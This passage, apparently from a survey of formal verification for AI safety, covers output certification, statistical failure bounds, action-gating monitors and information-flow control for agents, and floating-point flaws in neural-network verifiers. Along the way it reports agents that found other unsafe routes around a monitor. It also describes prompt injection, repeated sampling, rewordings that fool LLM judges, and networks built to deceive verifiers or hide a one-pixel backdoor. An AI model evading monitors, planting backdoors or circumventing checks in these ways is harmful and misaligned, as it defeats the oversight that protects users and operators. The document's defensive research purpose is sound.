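where the developer chooses $k$. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then declines to answer. A text that fails this test never gets out, and a text that passes has at most the probability on the right-hand side in each attempt. The probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the whole system releases $y$ therefore satisfies

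$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y).$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For example, if a 20-token text is off the subject and the guide gives its tokens an average probability of $2^{-10}$ (about 0.001), the limit with $k = 5$ and a single attempt is $2^{100} \times 2^{-200} = 2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. If the text is on the subject and the average is $2^{-3}$, the limit is $2^{40}$, which restricts nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

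The filter also rejects some good answers. In a test of Llama-3-8B on medical questions, the model scored 73.4% without the filter. The score fell to 66.7% when Emde and colleagues required a limit of $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic text in their test set, and to 47.7% when they required $10^{-10}$.

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, not of all of them together. Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the limits is impractical because there are far too many forbidden texts. Yet they suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a company that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year from a given set. At 315 million requests a year, each text could appear about 0.3 times a year, so a set of 1,000 texts could produce about 315 off-topic answers a year. The company would have to divide its limit by the number of texts in the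 set.

An answer can also stay on the subject and be unsafe. The guide's input does not include the question, so it cannot be used to check whether an answer suits the question. Emde and colleagues note that "Once a year" is a good answer about filing a tax report and a terrible one about how often to shower. They also expect the guide to have trouble distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot with this certificate could therefore recommend a dangerous dose in ordinary medical language.

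### What 3,000 trials without a failure establish

Statistical bounds need no access to the model's probabilities and work for answers of any length. The earlier rule of thumb, a limit of about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure, comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

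$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

A limit of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. (The two-sided interval that Nazeri and colleagues use gives a slightly higher limit, 0.12%.)

Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. If each trial is a ten-minute run of an agent, they add up to 57 years of running time, which can be split across many machines.

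The calculation also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial is a single action and an agent takes 50 actions per run, a limit of 0.1% per action allows failures in up to 5% of runs. The trials must also be independent. If a developer tests 100 rewordings of each of 30 requests, and whether the model fails depends mainly on the request, the 3,000 results provide little more evidence than 30 would.

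Wadhwa and colleagues combined sound limits for each prompt with a statistical bound by treating their 300 prompts per task as a random sample from a larger collection of requests and adversarial instructions. For every model, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection gave the model a more than 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked set. The paper's introduction gives the 42% figure for all three tasks, but its results show lower figures for the other two, namely at least 27% for insecure code and, for the best model, at least 14% for toxicity.

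### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The 0.1% limit does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose a certain phrase always makes an agent fail, and one ordinary prompt in ten million contains it. The chance that 3,000 random trials include the phrase is 0.03%, so the agent will almost certainly pass. The limit is correct for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds the phrase can make the agent fail every time. Testing with known attacks helps only against similar attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues certified the risky share only for their own collection of adversarial instructions, and an attacker can write others.

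Enumeration has the same weakness once outsiders can add text to the prompt. The taxi's prompt contained only its position and fuel level, so the tool could try every prompt the taxi might receive. If an agent reads web pages, whoever writes a page also writes part of the prompt, and the number of possible states is unlimited.

An attacker can also repeat a prompt. If the chance of a forbidden answer is at least $6 \times 10^{-7}$, as in the test by Nazeri and colleagues, about 1.2 million attempts are enough for an even chance of getting one. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model can instead use software to select the unlikely tokens directly.

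Of the probability limits described here, only domain certification covers every prompt an attacker might write. Repeated requests weaken its guarantee too, since a text with a limit of $10^{-5}$ per request could appear ten times in a million requests. The guarantee also requires every answer to pass through the filter. A company can ensure this when it runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has the main model's weights can run it without the filter.

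## Proving the safety of the system around the model

Domain certification works for every prompt because its limit doesn't depend on the prompt. For an agent, a proof can be independent of the language model as well as the prompt. The verifier assumes that the model may propose any action at any time, then proves that the software around it never carries out a forbidden one.

### Allowing for every action

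This assumption is the coarsest sound over-approximation of a policy. It replaces the network with the set $A$ of all actions that the agent's tools can express. On its own it would make almost every proof fail, since $A$ includes the harmful actions. The system therefore needs a gate $g$, a program that receives each proposed action and either passes it on or does nothing instead. The reachable sets become

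$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, g(s,a), w) : s \in R_t,\ a \in A,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

The formula no longer contains the policy $\pi$, so nobody has to verify anything about the network, however large it is. The proof concerns $g$, which may be a few lines of ordinary code.

Suppose an agent may pay out at most £1,000 a day. The gate tracks the day's total $m$ and allows a payment $v$ only if $m + v \le 1000$. The total starts at 0 and no payment can take it above 1,000, so $m \le 1000$ is an invariant, like those used to prove that a vehicle stays safe indefinitely. The proof holds for every prompt, even if an attacker controls the model or a new model replaces it.

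Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calls a gate sound if the actions it lets through are safe for every possible stream of proposals. A gate that blocks everything is sound, so Ray also requires that the gate never alter a stream that already obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only for safety properties. The rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, for example, is not a safety property. The gate must allow or block the payment before any confirmation arrives. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may alter a stream that would have obeyed the rule. Ray traces the result to Schneider's work in 2000 on monitors for ordinary programs. In reinforcement learning, researchers call such gates shields.

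### Reference monitors

A reference monitor checks each action an agent proposes against a policy document before the action is carried out. The term goes back to a 1972 US Air Force study of computer security. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same step-by-step argument as the payment example to prove that a monitor keeps an agent out of unsafe states for any finite run, even if the model is adversarial. The proof assumes that the monitor interprets every action correctly and that nobody can tamper with it. Every action must also go through the monitor, because it can't block actions that bypass it.

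These assumptions are most plausible when each tool does one simple thing. But many agents have a shell, which runs text commands on a computer, and a single command can start other programs with effects that are hard to predict. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a command's effects instead of its text. Its shell runs the command in an isolated environment, holds back file changes until the command has finished, and inspects each network request before sending it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) instead has the agent write its actions as code in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. The compiler rejects any program that uses permissions the agent doesn't have.

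### Security labels as an abstract domain

Many policies depend on where data came from, which a monitor can track with labels. In the simplest scheme, every file, message and tool result is labeled either public or confidential. These labels form a small abstract domain, in which "public" stands for all data computed only from public sources and "confidential" stands for all data computed from any sources. The second set contains the first, so labeling public data as confidential is sound but imprecise, like using an interval that is too wide. When a program combines two pieces of data, the bounding rule gives the result the stricter label.

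*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses sets of permitted readers as labels. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. A separate pair of labels, trusted and untrusted, tracks influence instead of secrecy to guard against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant for the agent. The monitor can refuse a payment if untrusted text might have influenced the decision to make it.

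The language model needs a bounding rule too. Costa and colleagues give its output the strictest label found in its input, which is sound whatever the network does with the text, but very coarse. If an agent reads a confidential contract and then writes "Thanks, see you on Monday", the monitor treats the message as confidential and blocks it from leaving the company. This false alarm stops harmless work, whereas one from Astrée took up an engineer's time. It has the same cause as the false alarm for $x - x$, because the label doesn't record how the output depends on the input.

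The monitor could instead ask a person to approve the message. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Too many false alarms can therefore lead people to approve messages that should be blocked.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues built Fides, a planner that reduces over-marking by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses actions. When a tool returns an untrusted email, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still have the email forwarded, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise it. Either way, the decision to act depends only on trusted input.

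Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data never flows directly into anything public. An agent's choices may still reveal confidential information. If it books a meeting room only when a confidential report shows a loss, anyone who sees the booking can infer the loss. Preventing this would require a stronger property called noninterference. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially ban every publicly visible tool call after the agent had read anything confidential.

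Fides was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Simple planner, no checks | Simple planner with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack messages | 93 | 20 | 48 |

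Average task completion falls from 84% without checks to 50% with Fides, compared with 42% for the simple planner with checks. Some of this loss comes from GPT-4o's mistakes in using variables. With o1, a stronger model from the same year, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Other losses would remain even with a perfect model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

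With the checks on, no attack succeeded by the researchers' own count, compared with 152 successes against the simple planner without checks. However, they had marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels were therefore certain to cover the attacks in the test, whereas a company would have to decide which sources to trust without knowing where an attack will come from. (Microsoft (2026) offers Fides as an experimental part of its software for building agents.)

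Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a form of noninterference for any agent written in their small programming language, including agents that write and run code. The guarantee doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. Lean checks the proofs, which apply to the program that actually calls the model. They also found that the labels in CaMeL, an earlier planner, fail to track some flows of confidential data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The theorem guarantees that the program tracks labels correctly, but the policy may still permit a harmful action.

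Kim and colleagues compared their labelled shell with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that an action is safe. On office-style tasks, the labelled shell made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task, but the share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 percentage points. On a benchmark of programming and system tasks, it made 22.5 times fewer requests, but completion fell by 9.7 points. They also tested the any-action assumption by letting an attacker dictate everything the model wrote after an injection. None of the 19 attacks succeeded.

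### Policies as verified code

A monitor's policy can contain mistakes, and *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a program verifier to look for them. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The verifier, Nagini, then tries to prove that if the first conditions hold before the function runs, the second will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises its code. The user still has to check that the conditions express what the request meant.

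The proof covers the function but not its inputs. At run time, another call to a language model reads the agent's text and extracts what the function needs, such as a list of recipients. In an example in VeriGuard's prompt, an email has two recipients, one given by address and the other only by name. The extractor fills in an address for the second person that appears nowhere in the text. If the agent then used a different address, the function would have approved an address the email wasn't sent to, even though it worked as proved.

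On a benchmark of ten simulated agents under four types of attack, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four language models. With three of the models, the agents' task completion rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents not under attack, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it was slightly higher. These results don't show how much the proof contributed. A guardrail that asked a language model whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, though agents using it completed fewer tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification.

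How the system responded to a violation mattered more. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent about the violation and asking for a new plan let it complete 62% of tasks, but 12% of attacks succeeded because the agent could ignore the warning. Combining the warning with a block on the offending tool call stopped all attacks and let the agent complete 63% of tasks.

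Mondl and colleagues translated a medical-records policy into Cedar, a permissions language that does not need VeriGuard's extraction step when the tool call already contains the relevant facts in a fixed format. The program that applies the rules runs outside the model and blocks the action if anything goes wrong. But Cedar does not store earlier requests. To enforce the rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before opening a record, other software has to save the fact that the verification happened and supply it with the request.

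The number of blocked runs that Mondl and colleagues reported doesn't measure how much work agents could still finish. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing a record. A live agent might respond to a refusal by doing both and then complete the task, but a recorded run can't show whether it would. Blocking can also make some attacks succeed. When Ray reran 389 tasks with a language model as the gate, 34 attacks that had succeeded without the gate failed, but five that had failed without it succeeded.

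### Uncertain labels

A monitor can check an address against an approved list, but it needs a classifier to judge whether a message contains personal data or trade secrets. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, written mainly at Google DeepMind, shows how to combine the classifier's probabilities without losing soundness.

In its main example, a user sends an agent two messages about a company's unreleased revenue figures. The agent then wants to send a summary of both to an outside service, which the policy forbids if either message is sensitive. A classifier gives the messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message passes both and allows the action. But the policy concerns the chance that at least one is sensitive. If the two judgements are independent, this is

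$$1 - (1-0.45)(1-0.25) \approx 0.59.$$

They may well not be independent, since both messages concern the same project. To cover every possibility, let $p_{10}$ be the probability that only the first message is sensitive, $p_{01}$ that only the second is, $p_{11}$ that both are and $p_{00}$ that neither is. The monitor solves a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & p_{10} + p_{01} + p_{11}\\
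\text{subject to}\quad & p_{10} + p_{11} = 0.45, \qquad p_{01} + p_{11} = 0.25,\\
& p_{00} + p_{10} + p_{01} + p_{11} = 1, \qquad \text{all } p \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints turn the objective into $0.70 - p_{11}$, which is largest when $p_{11} = 0$. The chance that at least one message is sensitive is therefore at most 0.70, so a sound monitor with an overall threshold of 0.5 blocks the action. This could be a false alarm, because the true chance is 0.45 if the second message is sensitive only when the first is.

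The same method follows data through a series of commands. Suppose file A is sensitive with probability 0.9, and the agent cleans it with a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then merges the result with file B, which is sensitive with probability 0.2. The merged file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A was sensitive and the redaction failed. Assuming independence gives 27.2%, but the linear program gives 30%. Assuming independence can also cause much larger errors. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, multiplying the failure rates gives 1%, but a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again.

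The exact program needs a variable for every combination of facts, which for 50 facts is about $10^{15}$. The relaxation keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair, which is 1,275 numbers, and arranges them in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which is true of the matrix of any probability distribution. The relaxation therefore allows every solution of the exact program, so its maximum is at least as high. It can be higher because some matrices that meet the condition don't come from any distribution. For the two messages, the constraints given in the paper allow the probability of the pair to fall to about −0.10, which raises the bound from 0.70 to 0.80. Requiring that probability to be at least zero brings the bound back to 0.70.

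The researchers tested the relaxation on 197 recorded agent runs from one benchmark and 377 from another, leaving out any that were too complex for the exact program. At a threshold of 0.5, the relaxation blocked the same runs that the exact program would have. Sampling under the independence assumption caught 70% of these runs in the first benchmark and 92% in the second, and separate thresholds caught 70% and 95%. The relaxation took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run, fast enough to use while an agent works. An earlier sound method took 1 second on the first benchmark and 7 on the second.

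These results show that the relaxation is close to the exact program, but they do not show that it would block few harmless actions in practice. The experiment used randomly generated classifier probabilities and redaction tool failure rates, and counted a run as a violation if its worst-case risk exceeded the threshold. It did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

Long runs are a problem for any method that allows for every possible dependence between messages. If each message an agent reads has a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the chance that a summary of them all is sensitive reaches 50% after 25 messages and 100% after 50. If the messages were independent, the chance would still be about 64% after 50. The monitor can tighten the bound only with better detectors or with evidence about how their errors are related.

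The guarantee also assumes that attackers don't cause the detector's errors. Developers estimate the detector's failure rate from a sample, so the estimate may not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. The paper suggests that developers could use these detectors only on trusted inputs or train them to resist manipulation, but it does not test whether either is enough. Ray's experiments give some reason to doubt that ordinary detectors resist manipulation. A short change to the text that language-model judges read raised the share of violations they missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, even though the proposed action stayed the same.

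### Harm that a monitor leaves out

A monitor of tool calls doesn't restrict what the model tells the user. Mondl and colleagues point out that their rules can deny a tool call but not a conversation, and Fides by default treats answers to the user as harmless. If an untrusted email leads the model to write a misleading summary, the agent has taken no forbidden action. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only changed text as successful. This kind of proof establishes almost nothing about a chatbot whose only action is to answer questions about medicines.

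Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a policy allows an agent to delete any file that has a backup, and to delete any backup more than a month old. The agent can delete a file and then its only backup without breaking either rule. A monitor that tracks copies could require that at least one always remain, but somebody has to think of that rule first. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found other unsafe ways to reach the same goal. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

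If the policy forbids everything it doesn't explicitly permit, people have to think of fewer rules, because the monitor blocks unforeseen kinds of action by default. This doesn't help when an agent uses a permitted action in a way nobody foresaw. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), the rules are often unstated even in research, where most existing benchmarks for agents specify no safety or security requirements that a program could check.

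The same paper is nonetheless optimistic about agents built for one domain. Where benchmarks include such requirements, simple programs can enforce many of them without reducing the work that agents complete. In many deployments, the dangerous acts are tool calls. An accounts agent can do more damage with one payment than with anything it writes to its user, and a limit on payments can be enforced without a theory of what text means. This argument is weaker for an agent that may send any email to anyone. The tool call is easy to recognise, but whether it does harm may depend entirely on the email's text.

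## Errors in verifiers and evidence from deployed systems

A proof that an accounts agent can't pay out more than £1,000 a day protects the company only if the verifier made no mistake and the program in use is the one it analysed. Both are easy to check for a payment gate, which is a few lines long and can count in whole pence. They are harder to check for a neural network, because it performs millions of additions on numbers the computer has to round. The verifiers that analyse neural networks are also large programs with bugs.

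### Rounding

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits. The double-precision format keeps about 16 decimal digits and rounds off the rest after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example

$$10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}.$$

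The computer gets 0 if it works from left to right, because the sum of $10^{20}$ and 2020 rounds back to $10^{20}$. It gets 2020 if it cancels the two large numbers first.

Most verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, and many also fail to account for rounding errors when computing their own bounds. A property they prove can therefore be false for the network that actually runs.

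In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found such failures in ordinary trained networks. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small image classifiers trained to be robust. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then had the verifier find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer. Starting from that changed image, they made tiny random changes, looking for one where rounding errors would make the network give a wrong answer.

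One study tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, or 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, it found a misclassified image inside a region that the verifier had certified. One implementation, which uses a fast but less accurate way of computing convolutions, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Such failures probably rarely happen by chance, because the method starts from images at the edge of what the verifier can certify. Looser bounds also give some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the darkened versions, so it did not falsely certify any darkened digit. But an attacker who can choose the network's weights can defeat CROWN too. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly certified, and found misclassified inputs for all five implementations.

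Jia and Rinard reject safety margins as a remedy for rounding errors because a network can magnify such an error by any amount. A developer using a safety margin might, for example, prove robustness to changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only up to 0.09999.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Zombori and colleagues designed a network in which one neuron, on some inputs, computes $\omega - \omega + 1$ for a huge number $\omega$. When the network runs, the large numbers cancel first and the result is 1. The solver inside MIPVerify adds the numbers in a different order, loses the 1, and treats the neuron as always 0. The verifier then misses everything the network does when that neuron is active. Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify with $\omega$ between $2^{54}$ and $2^{70}$ and with three solvers, and it gave the wrong answer at every setting.

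A weight of $\omega = 2^{54}$, about 18 quadrillion, would look suspicious, but an attacker can spread it over 20 layers as a product of weights that average about 6.5. This version still fooled all three solvers in more than 90% of trials at that value of $\omega$, and in every trial at larger values.

Zombori and colleagues also used the neuron to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. The altered network passes verification exactly as the original does, but brightening the top-left pixel triggers whatever behaviour the attacker chose. That pixel is black in every image in the dataset, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. Making very small random changes to the weights defeats this attack, though Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

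Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can be wrong about a deployed network if it analyses the idealised version. Suppose a neuron computes $(10^{20} + 1) - 10^{20}$. The verifier correctly calculates 1, but a computer that follows this order in double precision gets 0. Because machines differ in the order of their additions and the number of digits they keep, a malicious developer can use such neurons to detect where the network is running. The network could then behave well on one machine and reverse its answers on another, despite having been certified.

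### The same model on different machines

Honest developers face a milder version of this problem. Jia and Rinard found that their five implementations usually gave slightly different numbers after a single layer. In a language model, differences like these can change the text of an answer.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even if the developer has removed all deliberate randomness. A server usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds up the terms of a long sum. Different hardware can also change this order, which affects how the result is rounded. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that it can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a small difference in rounding can change which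 one ranks higher. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and the rest of the answer continues from there.

A certificate for a language model must therefore specify the weights, number format, software, hardware and batching. Alternatively, the proof can cover every order in which the machine might add the numbers, but this gives looser bounds. The exhaustive searches of an agent's states described earlier rely on the same prompt always producing the same answer. Fixing the random seed may not ensure this if other users' requests can change the batch.

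Rounding makes it hard even to agree on what counts as a violation. The neural-network verification competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers could therefore have to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified region, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in such borderline cases the verdict is repeatable but still depends on the chosen software.

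### Wrong answers from leading tools

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, so a tool that guessed would have to be right about 94% of the time to break even. But the organisers usually don't know the true answer. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, Kaulen and colleagues require the second tool to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore isn't penalised if nobody finds a counterexample.

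In 2023, a verifier called Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. No other tool could refute any of these results, but they later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Some claims of proof are unsound by design. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

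Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on problems with known violations. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct answers at nearby inputs that an attack might try. They then discarded every planted violation that strong attacks could find, which left 206. The benchmark also contains problems without planted violations, so a developer can't pass by making the verifier reject everything.

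| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Two with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
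| PyRAT | 0 | None |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools used a library that mishandled average pooling, which slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library was written as if the window always moves by its own width, which was not true of these networks. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The two tools could have confirmed each other's false proofs, so agreement between tools is weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to its external solver.

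The clean results for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are encouraging but limited. Neither tool could handle the vision transformers, and a tool that returns "unknown" cannot give a false proof. On several types of network, PyRAT also proved fewer of the ordinary problems than α,β-CROWN. Passing this benchmark shows only that a verifier avoided errors on the networks tested.

The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind. They will become more useful if more verifiers are written by AI, as vibecheck, the second-place tool, was. ACT, another entrant, tests itself by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results fall within its computed bounds. A result outside the bounds proves that there is a bug, but passing the test doesn't prove that the bounds are sound.

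### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With two decimal places, for example, it would enclose one third in $[0.33, 0.34]$. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers based on over-approximation, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, do this in a way that also accounts for rounding errors in a straightforward implementation of the network. PyRAT can use GPUs for large networks, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs.

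These bounds still depend on how the deployed network does its arithmetic. A faster convolution method or a number format with fewer digits can produce larger errors than the verifier allowed for. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Using exact arithmetic throughout the verifier would not solve this problem, because the results would apply only to a network that also computed exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

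The network can also be changed so that rounding no longer matters. Suppose every weight is a multiple of $s_1$ and every input to a layer is a multiple of $s_0$. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the computer's error is never more than $E$, and

$$s_0s_1 > 2E,$$

rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of $s_0s_1$ always recovers the exact value. With a spacing of 0.01 and an error of at most 0.004, for instance, a computed value of 3.143 must stand for 3.14. All implementations that meet the error limit then give the same answer, and the verifier can analyse that answer exactly. The disadvantage is that developers have to train a network to work with these coarser numbers, and researchers have studied such networks less than ordinary ones.

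### Proofs that another program can check

Careful rounding doesn't prevent programming mistakes like the pooling bug. One safeguard is for the verifier to write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Users then have to trust only the checker, not the verifier's search or optimisations.

A checker can easily confirm a violation by running the network on the reported input. Proving that no violation exists takes more work. One version of Marabou records a tree that shows how it split the problem and why no violation is possible in each final case. For the two-input maximum network, the tree would contain the two cases described earlier. The checker would confirm that they cover every input and that neither allows an output above 1.

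These trees can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because their size depends on the number of splits. Recording them takes a lot of memory, and a verifier may have to switch off optimisations that its proof format doesn't support.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to make the proofs smaller by first making the network smaller. Their method removes neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer that contains everything those neurons could have contributed. Suppose two neurons have ranges $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $[0.5, 0.7]$, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 1 and 2. Their combined contribution lies in

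$$[0.4 + 2(0.5),\; 0.6 + 2(0.7)] = [1.4,\; 2.0].$$

The smaller network uses this interval in place of the two neurons, and therefore over-approximates the original.

The full proof has two parts, one showing that the smaller network meets the specification and another showing that it over-approximates the original. Together they imply that the original meets the specification too. If the smaller network has a violation that the original doesn't, the method restores some detail and tries again. It writes a proof only after an ordinary verifier has succeeded, to avoid recording failed attempts. Elboher and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and leave its evaluation to future work, so the expected reduction in proof size is untested.

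The checker may have bugs too, but it is small enough that developers could write it in a language such as Lean and prove that it accepts only valid proofs. This is much more practical than verifying all of α,β-CROWN and the GPU software beneath it. Developers can also verify parts of the verifier, as ConstraintFlow does for bounding rules. But a rule that is sound for real numbers may be unsound when a program applies it in floating point. And if the verifier misreads the network file, the checker may accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

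### From benchmarks to systems in service

Most evidence about neural-network verification comes from academic benchmarks. Evidence from an industrial component is more informative because people outside the research community need the component to work. The strongest evidence would come from a certified component in service whose operator relies on the proof.

| Work | What the analysis covers | Closeness to use |
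|---|---|---|
| Competition image classifiers | Small changes to chosen images | Academic benchmark |
| Urban's braking-distance network | A decision to land or go around | Toy example of an industrial problem |
| Collins maintenance networks | Estimates of a component's remaining life | Benchmark from industry |
| Fides in Microsoft's agent software | Flow of confidential and untrusted data | Experimental product feature |
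| Airbus flight-control code | Absence of run-time errors | In service, but not a neural network |

Urban considers networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance in a system that warns of runway overruns. They replace a calculation that needs more time and computing power. Besides checking individual decisions, Urban asks whether changing one input alone could alter the decision. The analysis cuts the input space into pieces and tries to bound the network on each. With the finest pieces reported, intervals handled 77% to 84% of the input space, while DeepPoly handled all of it in under three seconds. The result demonstrates well what more precise bounds can do, but the worked example is the toy network described earlier, and it isn't evidence that an aircraft relies on such a network.

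Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed a more realistic problem to the competition. Its three networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. They use sensor data recorded over several time steps to estimate how long a part, such as a bearing or pump, will last before it needs repair or replacement. An estimate that is too high could delay maintenance until after the part has failed.

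The specifications reflect how an engineer might use the estimate. Some limit how much the estimate may change when between two and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when the readings change, or to stay within an expected range under certain conditions. Ladner and colleagues repeat Collins's description of the benchmark as a realistic use case for "future avionics systems", so it is evidence of industrial interest but not of a certified product. A second Collins benchmark is larger, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million varying inputs, but has only six problems.

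Collins cites the need for approval from certification authorities as a reason to assess networks for correctness and robustness. DO-178C, the established aviation software standard, calls for developers to trace code back to written requirements, but an individual trained weight has no requirement it can be traced to. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. A robustness proof could become part of the evidence for approval, but it would not show that the training data were suitable or that the sensors worked.

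Policy engines for agents are closer to everyday use than most verified networks because companies can put them around models they already run. However, Microsoft's version of Fides is still experimental.

Companies already deploy language models far larger than any network described here that has a sound certificate, so any case that these models are safe has to rest on other evidence, such as testing and monitoring. Verification could most easily strengthen the monitoring evidence, for example with a proof that an agent's tool calls can't bypass the monitor.
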